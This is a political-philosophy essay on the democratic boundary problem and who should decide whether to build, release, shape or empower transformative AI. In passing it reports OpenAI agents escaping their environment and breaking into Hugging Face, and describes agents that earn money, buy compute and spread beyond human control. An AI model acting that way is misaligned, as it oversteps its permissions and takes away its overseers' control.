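# Who should decide about transformative AI? The democratic boundary problem

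## The question and the decisions it concerns

Democracy is rule by the people, so every democratic decision depends on an earlier answer to who the people are. Political theorists call the group entitled to take part in a democratic decision the demos. The boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the demos for a given decision. Border disputes are the most familiar cases, but the problem also arises when a state considers whether emigrants or resident foreigners should vote.

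A few companies and governments now make decisions about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. These decisions may affect everyone alive and everyone born later, but very few of those people have any part in them. The charge that this is undemocratic is incomplete until the person making it can say who should have taken part, and democratic theorists have found that surprisingly hard to do.

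### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Northern Ireland shows how the problem arises among people who all accept democracy. In March 1973 the British government held a referendum on whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. According to *Taking the border out of politics* (Ward 2024), Prime Minister Edward Heath presented such polls as a way to take the border out of day-to-day politics. The poll drew on the principle of consent in a 1949 act, under which no part of Northern Ireland could leave the United Kingdom unless the Northern Irish parliament agreed. But the 1921 border enclosed a unionist majority, which Ward observes made consent look like a foregone conclusion. Most Catholic voters boycotted the poll, and 97.8 percent of the people who voted chose the United Kingdom.

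Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each voted on the Good Friday Agreement in 1998, while the people of Great Britain took part only through their government. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius points out that an old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have dismissed either electorate as a kind of gerrymandering, though the unionist and the nationalist could both be sincere democrats. Arrhenius also asks about the millions of Irish people who had left the island, some because of the conflict, and who had no vote under any of these proposals.

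Suppose unionists and nationalists agree to vote on the border but disagree about who should vote. Unionists propose the voters of Northern Ireland, and nationalists propose those of the whole island. The two sides could hold an earlier vote to choose between these electorates, but that vote would need an electorate too, and either group would probably choose itself. They would then need a still earlier vote to settle who takes part in that one, and so on. However many votes they add, the earliest will have an electorate that no vote has chosen.

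Arrhenius notes that the series is not guaranteed to end with an electorate that includes everybody, because the electorate need not grow from one round to the next.

The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up the people. By 1989 he had concluded that democratic theory alone could not settle the proper membership of democratic units. Frederick Whelan had reached a similar verdict in a 1983 article that did much to start the modern debate. He argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it presupposes the group and cannot also produce it. He wrote that "no procedural escape is possible" from the resulting regress. People commonly present democracy as the sole foundation of legitimate government, and Whelan thought the boundary problem should make them more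 modest.

One could also accept, without being troubled, that democracy is only a method. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that every people must define itself. If it excludes some of its members because of their religion, sex or race, observers may disapprove, but on Schumpeter's view they have no ground for calling it undemocratic. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, reports Dahl's answer that the American South was undemocratic to the extent that it denied Black people the vote, whereas Schumpeter's reasoning would arguably make Britain a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Dahl's verdict on the South is hard to give up, and anyone who shares it is judging an electorate by a democratic standard that no vote has set. Song concludes that democracy includes values as well as procedures, and that the circularity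 Whelan describes arises only if the values are left out. But Dahl's example concerns people excluded within an existing state. He was pessimistic about settling which unit should decide in the first place, and intuitions help much less with that question.

### Democracy as an ideal and as a method

The fullest reply to Whelan starts from a distinction between ideals and decision methods, which Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, borrowed from moral philosophy. An ideal is the goal by which people judge arrangements, and a decision method is a procedure they use to get closer to it. Utilitarians, for instance, hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Nobody can calculate this before every act, so a sensible utilitarian keeps promises and obeys the law as a rule of thumb, and checks now and then whether those rules serve the goal.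 The ideal could still be true even though it makes a poor everyday method.

Whelan could mean democracy as a method or as an ideal. If he means a method, the people who adopt it have some reason for doing so, and they can use that reason to decide whom to include. A utilitarian would define the electorate to produce the most welfare, while someone who values democracy as a protection for basic liberties would define it to protect them. The method isn't defective just because it can't determine who should use it. If he means an ideal, which Arrhenius understands as a fair distribution of power, then a standard of membership is part of the ideal. People work out that standard by argument, as they do with any other moral question, so they need no prior vote and the regress never begins.

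Arrhenius argues that democrats need not hold a vote to find out who belongs to the demos, just as no utilitarian thinks we find out what well-being is by asking which definition would produce the most of it. He adds that if a principle needed democratic approval before anyone could justly put it into a constitution, nobody could ever have been justified in introducing democracy to a country that lacked it.

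This seems to refute the claim that the boundary problem is logically insoluble. It does less to resolve the practical difficulty, because somebody still has to apply the standard and reasonable people will disagree about what it requires. Arrhenius partly concedes this in a footnote, where he considers a single vote on the meaning of the standard. He writes that, intuitively, such a vote should involve everyone, which is impossible in practice, though people might still try to approximate it. A theorist can therefore show that an electorate is the wrong one, but doing so gives them no right to impose a better one.

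The standard is also only one consideration among several. On Arrhenius's reading, members of the demos ought to have a say provided that this does not compromise other important ideals too much. So even if the demos for some AI decision is the whole world, decision-makers might not have to hold a world vote before acting if, for example, the delay would cause deaths.

Two candidates for the standard dominate the literature. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. According to the all-subjected principle, everyone a decision binds or coerces should have a say in it.

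### Four decisions about transformative AI

The question "Who should decide about AI?" combines several decisions, which different people make at different times. Four matter most here: whether to build a transformative system, whether to release it, what values and rules it should follow, and whether to give it governing authority.

In late 2026, companies decide whether to build transformative AI. Their founders and executives choose what to train and how fast, with oversight from their boards. They have considerable discretion. For example, after OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused parts of its own development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Some of the people building AI want others to share the decision. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote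 that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The US government has declined to slow the companies down. "We can't pause," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, arguing that China would not. A government that could stop the work but chooses to let it continue also shares in the decision.

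Companies also decide when to release a system, though the US executive has had a role since June 2026. An order that President Trump signed on June 2 lets developers submit their most advanced models for a security review of up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, as PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

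The director of the National Security Agency determines which models fall under the review, and the tests behind that determination may be secret. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials had a detailed framework ready by August and took a handful of companies through it, but did not plan to publish it. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but does not clearly define either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to make the framework public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan objected that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people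 can see and question it. These complaints concern what a government owes its own public, and they leave out the many people outside the United States who will live with the released models.

The values and rules that a system follows are again mostly the company's choice. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its chatbot Claude had scored 94 percent for political evenhandedness. People disagree about what evenhandedness means within any country, and even more so across all the countries where such a system is used, but no electorate helped decide what it should mean for Claude.

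The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is the nearest thing the companies have to a common set of rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX in later lists) signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The signatories promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The text mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

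The companies agreed to deadlines in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company promised to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when an independent board committee should also meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company writes its own standards, has its own board review compliance and hires its own auditor. The executive branch started the process, but Congress has not legislated on it and voters have had no direct part in it.

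Nobody has yet made the fourth decision, to give an AI system governing authority, although leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about whether anyone ever should. Governments would seem to be the ones to make it, since the authority is theirs, but AI systems might also gain that authority without anyone deciding to give it to them. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. If that happened, there would be no moment at which to consult a demos, however well theorists had defined it.

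Other governments can regulate what companies sell on their territory, but their joint agreements leave most of the power with those who already hold it. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation argued for rejecting global governance in favor of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's closing declaration emphasized voluntary, industry-led measures, according to MeriTalk, whereas the first such summit, in Britain in 2023, had focused on safety. All twenty G20 members, including China and Russia, have since endorsed a non-binding, US-backed framework for light regulation. American control is also limited by competition from China, where Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models not far behind the American ones, at times that no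 American voter or official decides.

In a television interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, suspected instead that Anthropic's warnings were meant to frighten legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence.

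Regulation by a national government would only partly answer Cooper's question. Authorizing a decision-maker means giving them the right to act on a group's behalf, which is different from approving of the result. If American voters had elected Amodei, or Congress had passed a law telling him what he could build, he would have been acting with the authority of Americans, but a viewer in Lagos or Jakarta could still have asked who elected him.

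### Worldwide reach, no exit, possible permanence

Decisions about nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases also affect people across borders and have raised similar questions for decades, but decisions about transformative AI combine three features to an unusual degree. The first is how widely their effects could spread. Basu reports that Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus for investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That is a personal judgment, and readers may think it far too high, but even a much smaller risk would fall on people who have never bought anything from Anthropic and whose governments have no influence over it. The benefits could spread just as widely, and so could disputes about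 who gets them.

The second is the lack of an exit. People need a say less when they can leave. A shareholder can sell, a customer can switch, and a resident who dislikes a town's rules can sometimes move. But someone who refuses to use an AI system still lives in the economy that the system changes. Even a country that bans a model can still face its effects on trade and war, and a ban would do little against agents of the kind Ball describes.

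The third feature is permanence, which differs among the four decisions. People who lose an ordinary vote can hope to win a later one. Northern Ireland voted in 1973 and again, on a very different question, in 1998. A company can withdraw a closed model after release, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that others have already copied. It can revise a system's values for as long as it controls the system. Governing authority may be much harder to take back from an AI system that has become more capable than its overseers, and extinction could not be reversed. If the wrong group makes a decision of that kind, the people who should have made it may never get the chance to undo it.

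## The case for national electorates, and its limits

Most people who call for democratic control of AI have an existing democracy in mind. They want Congress or the European Parliament to pass a law and would probably be satisfied if it did, though the viewer in Lagos would still have no say. Defenders of national electorates justify this exclusion by arguing that democracy depends on conditions that states provide and that no larger group has yet provided.

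### Solidarity, trust and enforcement

Song bases the case on political equality, which she considers part of what democracy is. Political equality requires equal votes, freedom of speech and conscience, and roughly equal chances to influence the result. People lack those chances when a few have far more money, knowledge or spare time than the rest. States are currently the main protectors of these conditions. Their legislatures define people's rights, their courts settle disputes about those rights, and their police can enforce the rulings.

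Political equality in turn depends on solidarity, by which Song means that people give each other's interests some weight for their own sake. A voter who drops a strongly held position to reach a compromise expects opponents to do the same another time. Better-off citizens have to pay for programs that keep poverty from shutting others out of politics. Self-interest might lead them to support insurance against their own bad luck, but not food stamps. David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, adds that people who lose a vote comply partly out of respect for fellow citizens, whom they expect to comply when they lose. Song thinks this kind of trust grows within lasting institutions. A demos that formed for one decision and then dissolved would have little of this trust, and its representatives would hardly know whom they answered to.

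Solidarity matters for transformative AI because the technology may create large winners and losers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that governments may have to support a significant part of the workforce for the long term, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. An existing state has a tax system and usually some tradition of sharing to draw on, while the world as a whole has neither.

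States can also compel AI companies to obey. The only other body that can now do so is the European Union, whose powers come from its member states. Amodei wants the government to regulate advanced models as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine each model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. No worldwide body has such a power. If a worldwide electorate voted against the release of an American model, it would have to ask the US government to enforce the decision.

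A world state could enforce its own decisions, but Song rejects that solution. She fears that it would become despotic and force the world's cultures to become alike, and that each person's voice would count for even less than in the largest existing countries.

Her evidence about size is weaker than her argument about institutions. Studies find the highest voter turnout in small countries such as Malta, but the real difference is between very small countries and all others, and the United States is far too large to benefit. If size were the main concern, it would count against an American electorate almost as much as against a global one.

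Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, makes a bolder claim for the national demos. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, he argues that a state settles whether it is democratically legitimate by reference only to its own citizens, because otherwise the question would stay open indefinitely. That may be right about a government's legitimacy at home, but it gives a Nigerian no reason to accept what the American government does to her.

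### Constituency, domain and scope

Miller thinks most theorists have misread the boundary problem by looking for a single rule about who should vote. He separates the constituency (the people entitled to take part in a decision), the domain (the area and people it applies to) and the scope (the issues a decision-making body may decide). Oxford City Council, for instance, decides about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services, and Miller sees nothing obviously undemocratic in that limit.

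Ideally the three match, so that a group of people decides about the place where they and only they live, on matters that are properly theirs. When the three do not match, any of them can change. Suppose a country sets fishing quotas for waters that its neighbor's boats also use. It could confine its quotas to waters that only its own boats use, give the neighbor's citizens a vote on the quotas, or hand the subject to a regional body.

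Narrowing the domain will rarely work for transformative AI, because a country that builds it cannot confine the consequences to its own territory. The alternatives are a larger constituency or a higher-level body, and Miller allows for both. He writes that decisions in some fields should move to higher-level bodies, and that two units may need to merge when neither can act without serious repercussions for the other. He also thinks that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate without direct democratic control. So although he often favors existing states, his framework gives them no permanent claim to decide this issue.

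His reasons for favoring states may even support a global electorate for AI. He wants boundaries to enclose people whose basic interests are closely linked, because a fixed majority is then unlikely to dominate the rest. If AI makes everyone's safety and livelihood depend on the same few decisions, humanity as a whole starts to fit that description.

Miller also relies on the fact that a demos normally decides many things. In a single vote the minority usually has no influence on the result, but over a long series of votes each person can expect to be on the winning side fairly often. An irreversible decision about AI breaks this pattern even within one country, because later votes could not compensate the losers.

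He could still deny that outsiders need a vote. In his view, people affected by a decision can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. A hiring committee should judge each candidate fairly, but the candidates do not sit on the committee, and firms bidding for a government contract do not help to award it. Perhaps American voters likewise owe Nigerians only fair consideration. But candidates stay off the committee because they would bias it, and an electorate voting on AI also has large interests of its own. If Americans expect most of the profits and share the dangers with everyone else, they are more like a firm that bids for a contract and also decides who wins it.

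### Whether democracies should lead

In debates about AI policy, the usual argument for national control is that if democracies do not lead, autocracies will. This argument has little to do with solidarity. After the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic listed the need for democracies to keep the lead as one of the subjects that should be central to the next summit.

Amodei set out the reasoning in June 2026. He expects powerful AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic strength. He imagines a data center equivalent to 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million could work on military strategy, for example, and another 10 million on making drones. He suggests that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI will allow deeper and perhaps permanent repression. He therefore argues that the most powerful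 nations should be democracies, or that there should at least be strong protections against such repression. He proposes a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and gradually admits other countries that meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has not been well demonstrated. He argues that a small advantage in models might not lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei cannot easily dismiss this concern, since he also warns about loss of control.

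Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that an engineered pathogen or a runaway system would endanger countries inside and outside the coalition alike. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and people expected to comply with rules should have had some part in shaping them. The nuclear age produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an inspection system meant for rivals as well as friends. Developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defenses.

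Amodei has since partly addressed the complaint about rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes that companies in democracies coordinate on limits to the pace of progress, with government support, and that democratic governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Ryan's complaint about developing countries still seems right.

Even if Amodei is right about the danger, he has shown only that the results would be better if democracies held this power than if autocracies did. People can approve of a result without having authorized anyone to bring it about. A passenger who grabs the wheel when the driver has a stroke does the right thing, but the other passengers have not chosen her to plan the rest of the trip. The people with the most to fear from autocracy often already live under one, and they would have no vote in the coalition either.

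The argument also requires the leading democracy to remain democratic. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years. The report finds US elections largely unaffected so far, but puts legislative constraints on the president at their lowest point in more than a century. Amodei shares some of this worry. He said in a CBS interview, quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer oversight or joint governance by several elected governments.

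### Nearness as a stand-in

Solidarity and trust may explain why democracy works within states, but they don't explain why the people inside a particular border were the right group to begin with. The philosopher Robert Goodin addresses this question in his chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He gives what he considers the best principled defense of today's electorates, then argues that it no longer works.

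The defense of national electorates is that people who live near each other are more certain to interact, and do so more often, on more subjects and with deeper effects. Each therefore has an interest in what the others do, and all can gain by taking one another's preferences into account. Standing rules also save them from negotiating each dispute from scratch. Goodin compares this to a firm that employs permanent staff instead of hiring day laborers.

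Japan was so closed just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived in 1853 that its people affected one another constantly and almost nobody else. Had it been a democracy, an electorate based on nearness would have consisted of the right people. Even then, Goodin argues, nearness would have mattered morally only because it indicated who affected whom. Trade, war and communication have since made it a poor indicator. Where people far apart affect each other as deeply and regularly as neighbors do, the reasons for deciding together apply to them too.

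This reasoning fits AI well. A model trained in California could take over the work of an office clerk in Manila, who might then have more at stake in the next release than many Californians do.

Goodin would keep local and national governments for local and national matters. He would add a higher tier with limited powers, where everyone affected or bound by foreign decisions would have one vote. He wants that tier to handle many subjects because people with little at stake in one are likely to have more at stake in another, which makes equal votes roughly fair overall. A world body that handled only AI would lack this balance.

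His argument refutes the appeal to nearness but not the appeal to solidarity. People can affect each other deeply without trusting each other, and a worldwide electorate might deliberate badly or refuse to share the gains. Song therefore gives a good reason to expect a larger demos to work poorly, but she does not show that a smaller one has authority over the people it leaves out. She accepts that states owe outsiders something. She suggests treaties in which states restrain themselves, seats in national legislatures for foreign representatives, who may speak and perhaps vote on some issues, and forums in which randomly chosen citizens of several countries discuss a shared problem. These would give outsiders a voice, though not an equal share in the decision.

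### How much of humanity a national vote would cover

An electorate can authorize someone to act on behalf of its members, including those who voted the other way, but not on behalf of people who were never members. About 8.3 billion people were alive in July 2026, according to the UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, which hardly changes the shares below. The figures for the United States and for democracies come from Nord and colleagues.

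| Residents of | Number | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 343 million | 4.1% |
| The European Union | about 450 million | 5.4% |
| All liberal democracies | 0.6 billion | 7% |
| All democracies | 2.2 billion | 26% |

The electorates are smaller than these numbers, since children and most foreign residents cannot vote. Nord and colleagues count India as an autocracy, which many people would dispute. Adding its roughly 1.5 billion people would bring the share of the world's population living in democracies to only about 45 percent.

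Even fewer people vote than are eligible. In the November 2026 midterm elections, 49 percent of eligible Americans voted, the second-highest midterm turnout in more than a century, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). Even if every resident had been eligible, voters at that turnout would have been only 2 percent of humanity, and a bare majority of them 1 percent.

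American voters elect members of Congress, whose views on AI come bundled with their views on everything else, and the United States has no national referendum on which they could vote on transformative AI directly. No country seems to have held a national vote on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process would have to start with that question. Anthropic and a nonprofit, for example, asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that Claude follows, but did not ask them whether Claude should exist. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* reports that in 2016 Sam Altman spoke of letting large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board for OpenAI, but this never happened.

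Both articles predict that the public would vote to stop, which is a guess. Truthdig cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but concerned people might vote for strict rules rather than a ban.

Voters authorize representatives in advance to decide questions that no campaign mentioned, and representatives often do, so the absence of a specific vote does not settle the matter. But the representatives still have to decide, and Congress has not legislated on whether companies may build or release transformative AI. A company that goes ahead because no law stops it has legal permission but no mandate. For the same reason, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace, even when an executive such as Amodei, whose company he says is currently winning the race, proposes to slow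 down.

### Decisions that affect foreigners

One could reply that states affect foreigners all the time. When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowers abroad can struggle to repay their debts. Farm subsidies in one country can lower the prices farmers get elsewhere. Hardly anyone demands a world vote on these policies, so it may seem odd to demand one on AI.

The examples show that a state may act within its borders even when foreigners feel the effects. But this permission doesn't give it authority over them. A homeowner doesn't need anyone's vote to paint her house a color the whole street hates, but she can't order her neighbors to paint theirs, and they may plant a hedge to block the view. Her permission also doesn't extend to storing explosives in the garage, even if her entire family votes for it.

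Farm subsidies are like the paint, since other governments can respond with tariffs or subsidies of their own, and a later government can repeal the policy. People judge differently when the harm is grave and hard to avoid. Miller notes that nuclear tests near a border are a popular example in this literature, and few people would say that a referendum in the testing country settled the matter. Dahl was even reluctant to dismiss the idea that Latin Americans should vote in US elections, because US policy affected them so much. Another contributor to Fung and Gray's collection observes that people can experience another country's democratic decision as domination.

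A country does not need the consent of foreign textbook publishers to let AI tutor its children, even though this may hurt their business. But letting a company build something with a serious chance of killing everyone endangers people abroad, much as storing explosives endangers the neighbors, and a unanimous vote at home would not weaken foreigners' objections.

The argument that democracies should lead is probably strongest as an appeal to self-defense, which might justify imposing some risk on bystanders. That justification would depend on whether the threat is real and whether a safer response exists, and voters can be wrong about both.

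### What a national electorate can authorize

A national electorate can license companies on its territory to build transformative AI, but it can accept the risks only for its own members. Its authority to forbid the work is more secure, because people are not normally entitled to have another country develop a technology for them. Refusal could still leave foreigners much worse off if, for instance, it delayed cures for common diseases.

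A national electorate can approve a closed model for use at home, since the company can keep that model out of countries that object. But it cannot approve an open-weight model for its own members only, because people everywhere can download a copy.

Decisions about AI systems' values and rules are the easiest to divide among countries. An electorate could choose the principles that systems in its schools and public offices must follow, and other countries could choose different ones. This would stop working if one system operated across borders or became far more powerful than the rest, since its values would affect people who had never used it.

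Voters could also let an AI system run some of their own public offices, much as they already delegate power to agencies, so long as later voters could take the power back. Otherwise, present voters would be deciding for everyone who came after them. But American voters have no authority over foreigners, so they cannot give that authority to an AI system.

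## The case for including everyone affected

A national electorate leaves out foreigners whose lives its decision may change or end. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so a national electorate is the wrong one. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea at least as far back as a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all", though democratic theorists took it up only in the last few decades.

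Arrhenius illustrates the appeal of including everyone affected with the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which stood on the south coast of Sweden, with all of Copenhagen within 40 kilometers across the water. Through their parliament, Swedish voters controlled the plant's site, its maintenance rules and the decision to close it, while the Danes could do little more than lobby. Yet Danes would probably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. The principle also excludes people whom a decision doesn't affect. Icelanders should have no say in what schools in Waco, Texas, teach, but they might deserve a say about the teachers' hair spray if it destroyed the ozone layer.

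### What a say is for

Two reasons support the principle. One is that people need some power to protect their interests, since decision-makers can easily discount harms to people who cannot vote them out. The other is self-government. Warren argues that people without a say in the decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they have little or no control over. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, appeal to personal autonomy, arguing that people should author their own lives and at least co-author the collective decisions that shape them.

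A wise and kind ruler could satisfy the first reason by protecting everyone's interests, but not the second, since people still would not be governing themselves. The same would be true of an AI company that looked after everyone's interests perfectly.

Both reasons require some account of which effects count. For Arrhenius, a decision affects me if I would be better off under one option than under another, on some measure of the interests that matter for democracy. He does not work that measure out. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks it clear that only harms can create a right to take part. Suppose a woman has a disease that transformative AI might cure. If AI companies stop work, she is no worse off than she is today, so on a strict reading of Lagerspetz she has no claim to a say in whether they stop. For Arrhenius, she has one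 of the largest stakes of anyone. Arrhenius seems right, since it would be strange to tell patients that a decision to end research on their illness did not affect them.

### Actually, probably or possibly affected

The principle also does not specify how certain an effect must be. It could include the people a decision turns out to affect, those it will probably affect, or everyone it might affect.

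The version that seems most natural includes only the people actually affected by a decision. Goodin showed in a 2007 article, which Lagerspetz discusses at length, that nobody can use this version to pick an electorate, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a transformative system. If it builds, everyone's life changes, so the whole world should vote. If it doesn't, most people go on as before and only its staff and investors notice a difference, so only they should vote. Nobody can know which group should vote until the result is in, and the result may depend on which group votes. If the staff and investors vote to build, everyone else should have had a vote too, and if the world votes against building, most of the voters had no right to take part.

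Goodin would include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. This covers the outcomes of proposals that never reach the ballot, because people also have an interest in what goes on it. As Lagerspetz explains, any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another. Goodin concludes that, ideally, nearly everyone alive could vote "on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and suggests looking for the closest feasible arrangements. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, holds that an ideal world need not limit who votes but should still limit what they may decide.

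Arrhenius thinks the circularity comes from a misunderstanding. In reply to a similar problem raised by Miller, he imagines a choice between two policies. One gives group X 10 units of benefit and takes 10 from group Y, while the other gives X 5 units and leaves Y as it was. The members of Y have 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, because their outcomes under the two policies differ by that amount. Who belongs in the electorate therefore depends on the choice people face, and they can know that before anyone votes. People who would have a stake only in some other choice are excluded. When the effects are uncertain, a person should have less influence the less likely they are to be affected, so most people would have almost no influence on most decisions.

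Arrhenius's reply doesn't resolve Goodin's worry about the agenda, because it works only once there is a fixed list of options, and somebody has to write that list. A company that asks the public which of two safety tests to run before a release has already decided to release. The people with the most at stake in that earlier decision may have hardly anything at stake in the choice between tests.

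Lagerspetz objects that theorists turned to the principle to work out where to draw boundaries, but if everyone belongs to every demos, there are no boundaries to draw. He also doubts that people can recover boundaries by asking what comes closest to the ideal. If a world vote on some matter is impossible, a national vote is not necessarily the next best option, because the reasons against deciding at the world level may also count against deciding at the national level.

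Goodin sees no harm in including too many people. He argues that those with nothing at stake would vote at random, so their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic, since people often vote from prejudice or from mistaken ideas about their own interests. If a million unaffected people vote alongside a thousand whose lives are at stake, the million could outvote the thousand.

### Where the versions converge

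For ordinary AI products, the three versions give different answers. Suppose a company updates a homework tutor that schools in one country use. The update actually affects some pupils and teachers. It probably affects a few competing firms, and it possibly affects almost anyone, if we count everything else the company could have done with its engineers. With transformative AI, most of these differences disappear.

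They disappear most clearly when the question is whether anyone should build transformative AI. A system that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did will probably affect nearly everyone alive. Refusing to build it would also have large effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Even if he is only partly right, everyone has something at stake in the choice, and the same people belong in the electorate whichever way it votes. A critic who measures effects against the way things are now, and concludes that a refusal changes nothing for most people, would have to maintain that losing a likely cure is not an effect.

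It is harder to say who is affected by one company's decision to build. If OpenAI stopped and its competitors carried on, a clerk in Manila might barely notice. She has a great deal at stake in whether anyone builds a transformative system, but perhaps very little in whether OpenAI does. Each company could truthfully tell her this, and she would never get a say in whether such a system is built, because nobody is putting that choice to a vote. This is the agenda problem again, and here it supports Goodin's broad reading. The relevant choice should be the one the companies and their governments could make together.

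Who a release decision affects depends on the model. A closed model that a company sells in one country will mainly affect people there. Anyone can use an open-weight model for or against anyone else, so it might affect people anywhere in the world, even if it will probably affect only a few. The people it might affect and the people it will probably affect are the same group only if the model is powerful enough to change life everywhere.

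The same holds for a system's values and rules. How an AI homework tutor explains the causes of a civil war is largely a matter for the country whose children use it, but the rules for when a superintelligence may deceive people, or whose orders it should follow in a war, affect everyone it deals with.

When an AI system is given governing authority, who has a stake depends on which powers it receives. If a city lets one run its buses, the passengers and taxpayers have nearly all the stakes. Foreigners have a great deal at stake in who runs a country's army or central bank, even though its voters may regard these as their own public offices too. If the system holds authority over the whole world and nobody can take it back, all three versions include everyone alive and leave open only how to treat people who are not born yet.

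For transformative AI, the all-affected principle leads to a worldwide demos even if Goodin's claim that everyone should vote on virtually everything is absurd. Lagerspetz's complaint that the principle draws no boundaries is also weaker if influence depends on real stakes in a real choice. The principle can then distinguish decisions about a homework tutor from decisions about superintelligence.

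### Suitors and meddlers

The best-known counterexample comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose to the same woman. Her decision will importantly affect all four, but hardly anyone thinks that the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

Arrhenius answers that a say does not have to be a vote. The suitors in Nozick's example may plead their case, and the woman may ignore them, because her interest in choosing whom to marry is so basic that it gives her a veto. Warren adds that democracy is valuable because it lets people govern their own lives, and a vote that imposed a husband on someone would defeat that purpose. In *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, Carens (2024) grants that Nozick has refuted incautious versions of the principle, but thinks the example makes the woman look freer than she was. When Nozick wrote, in the early 1970s, she could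 not have married another woman, because the democratic process had excluded that option.

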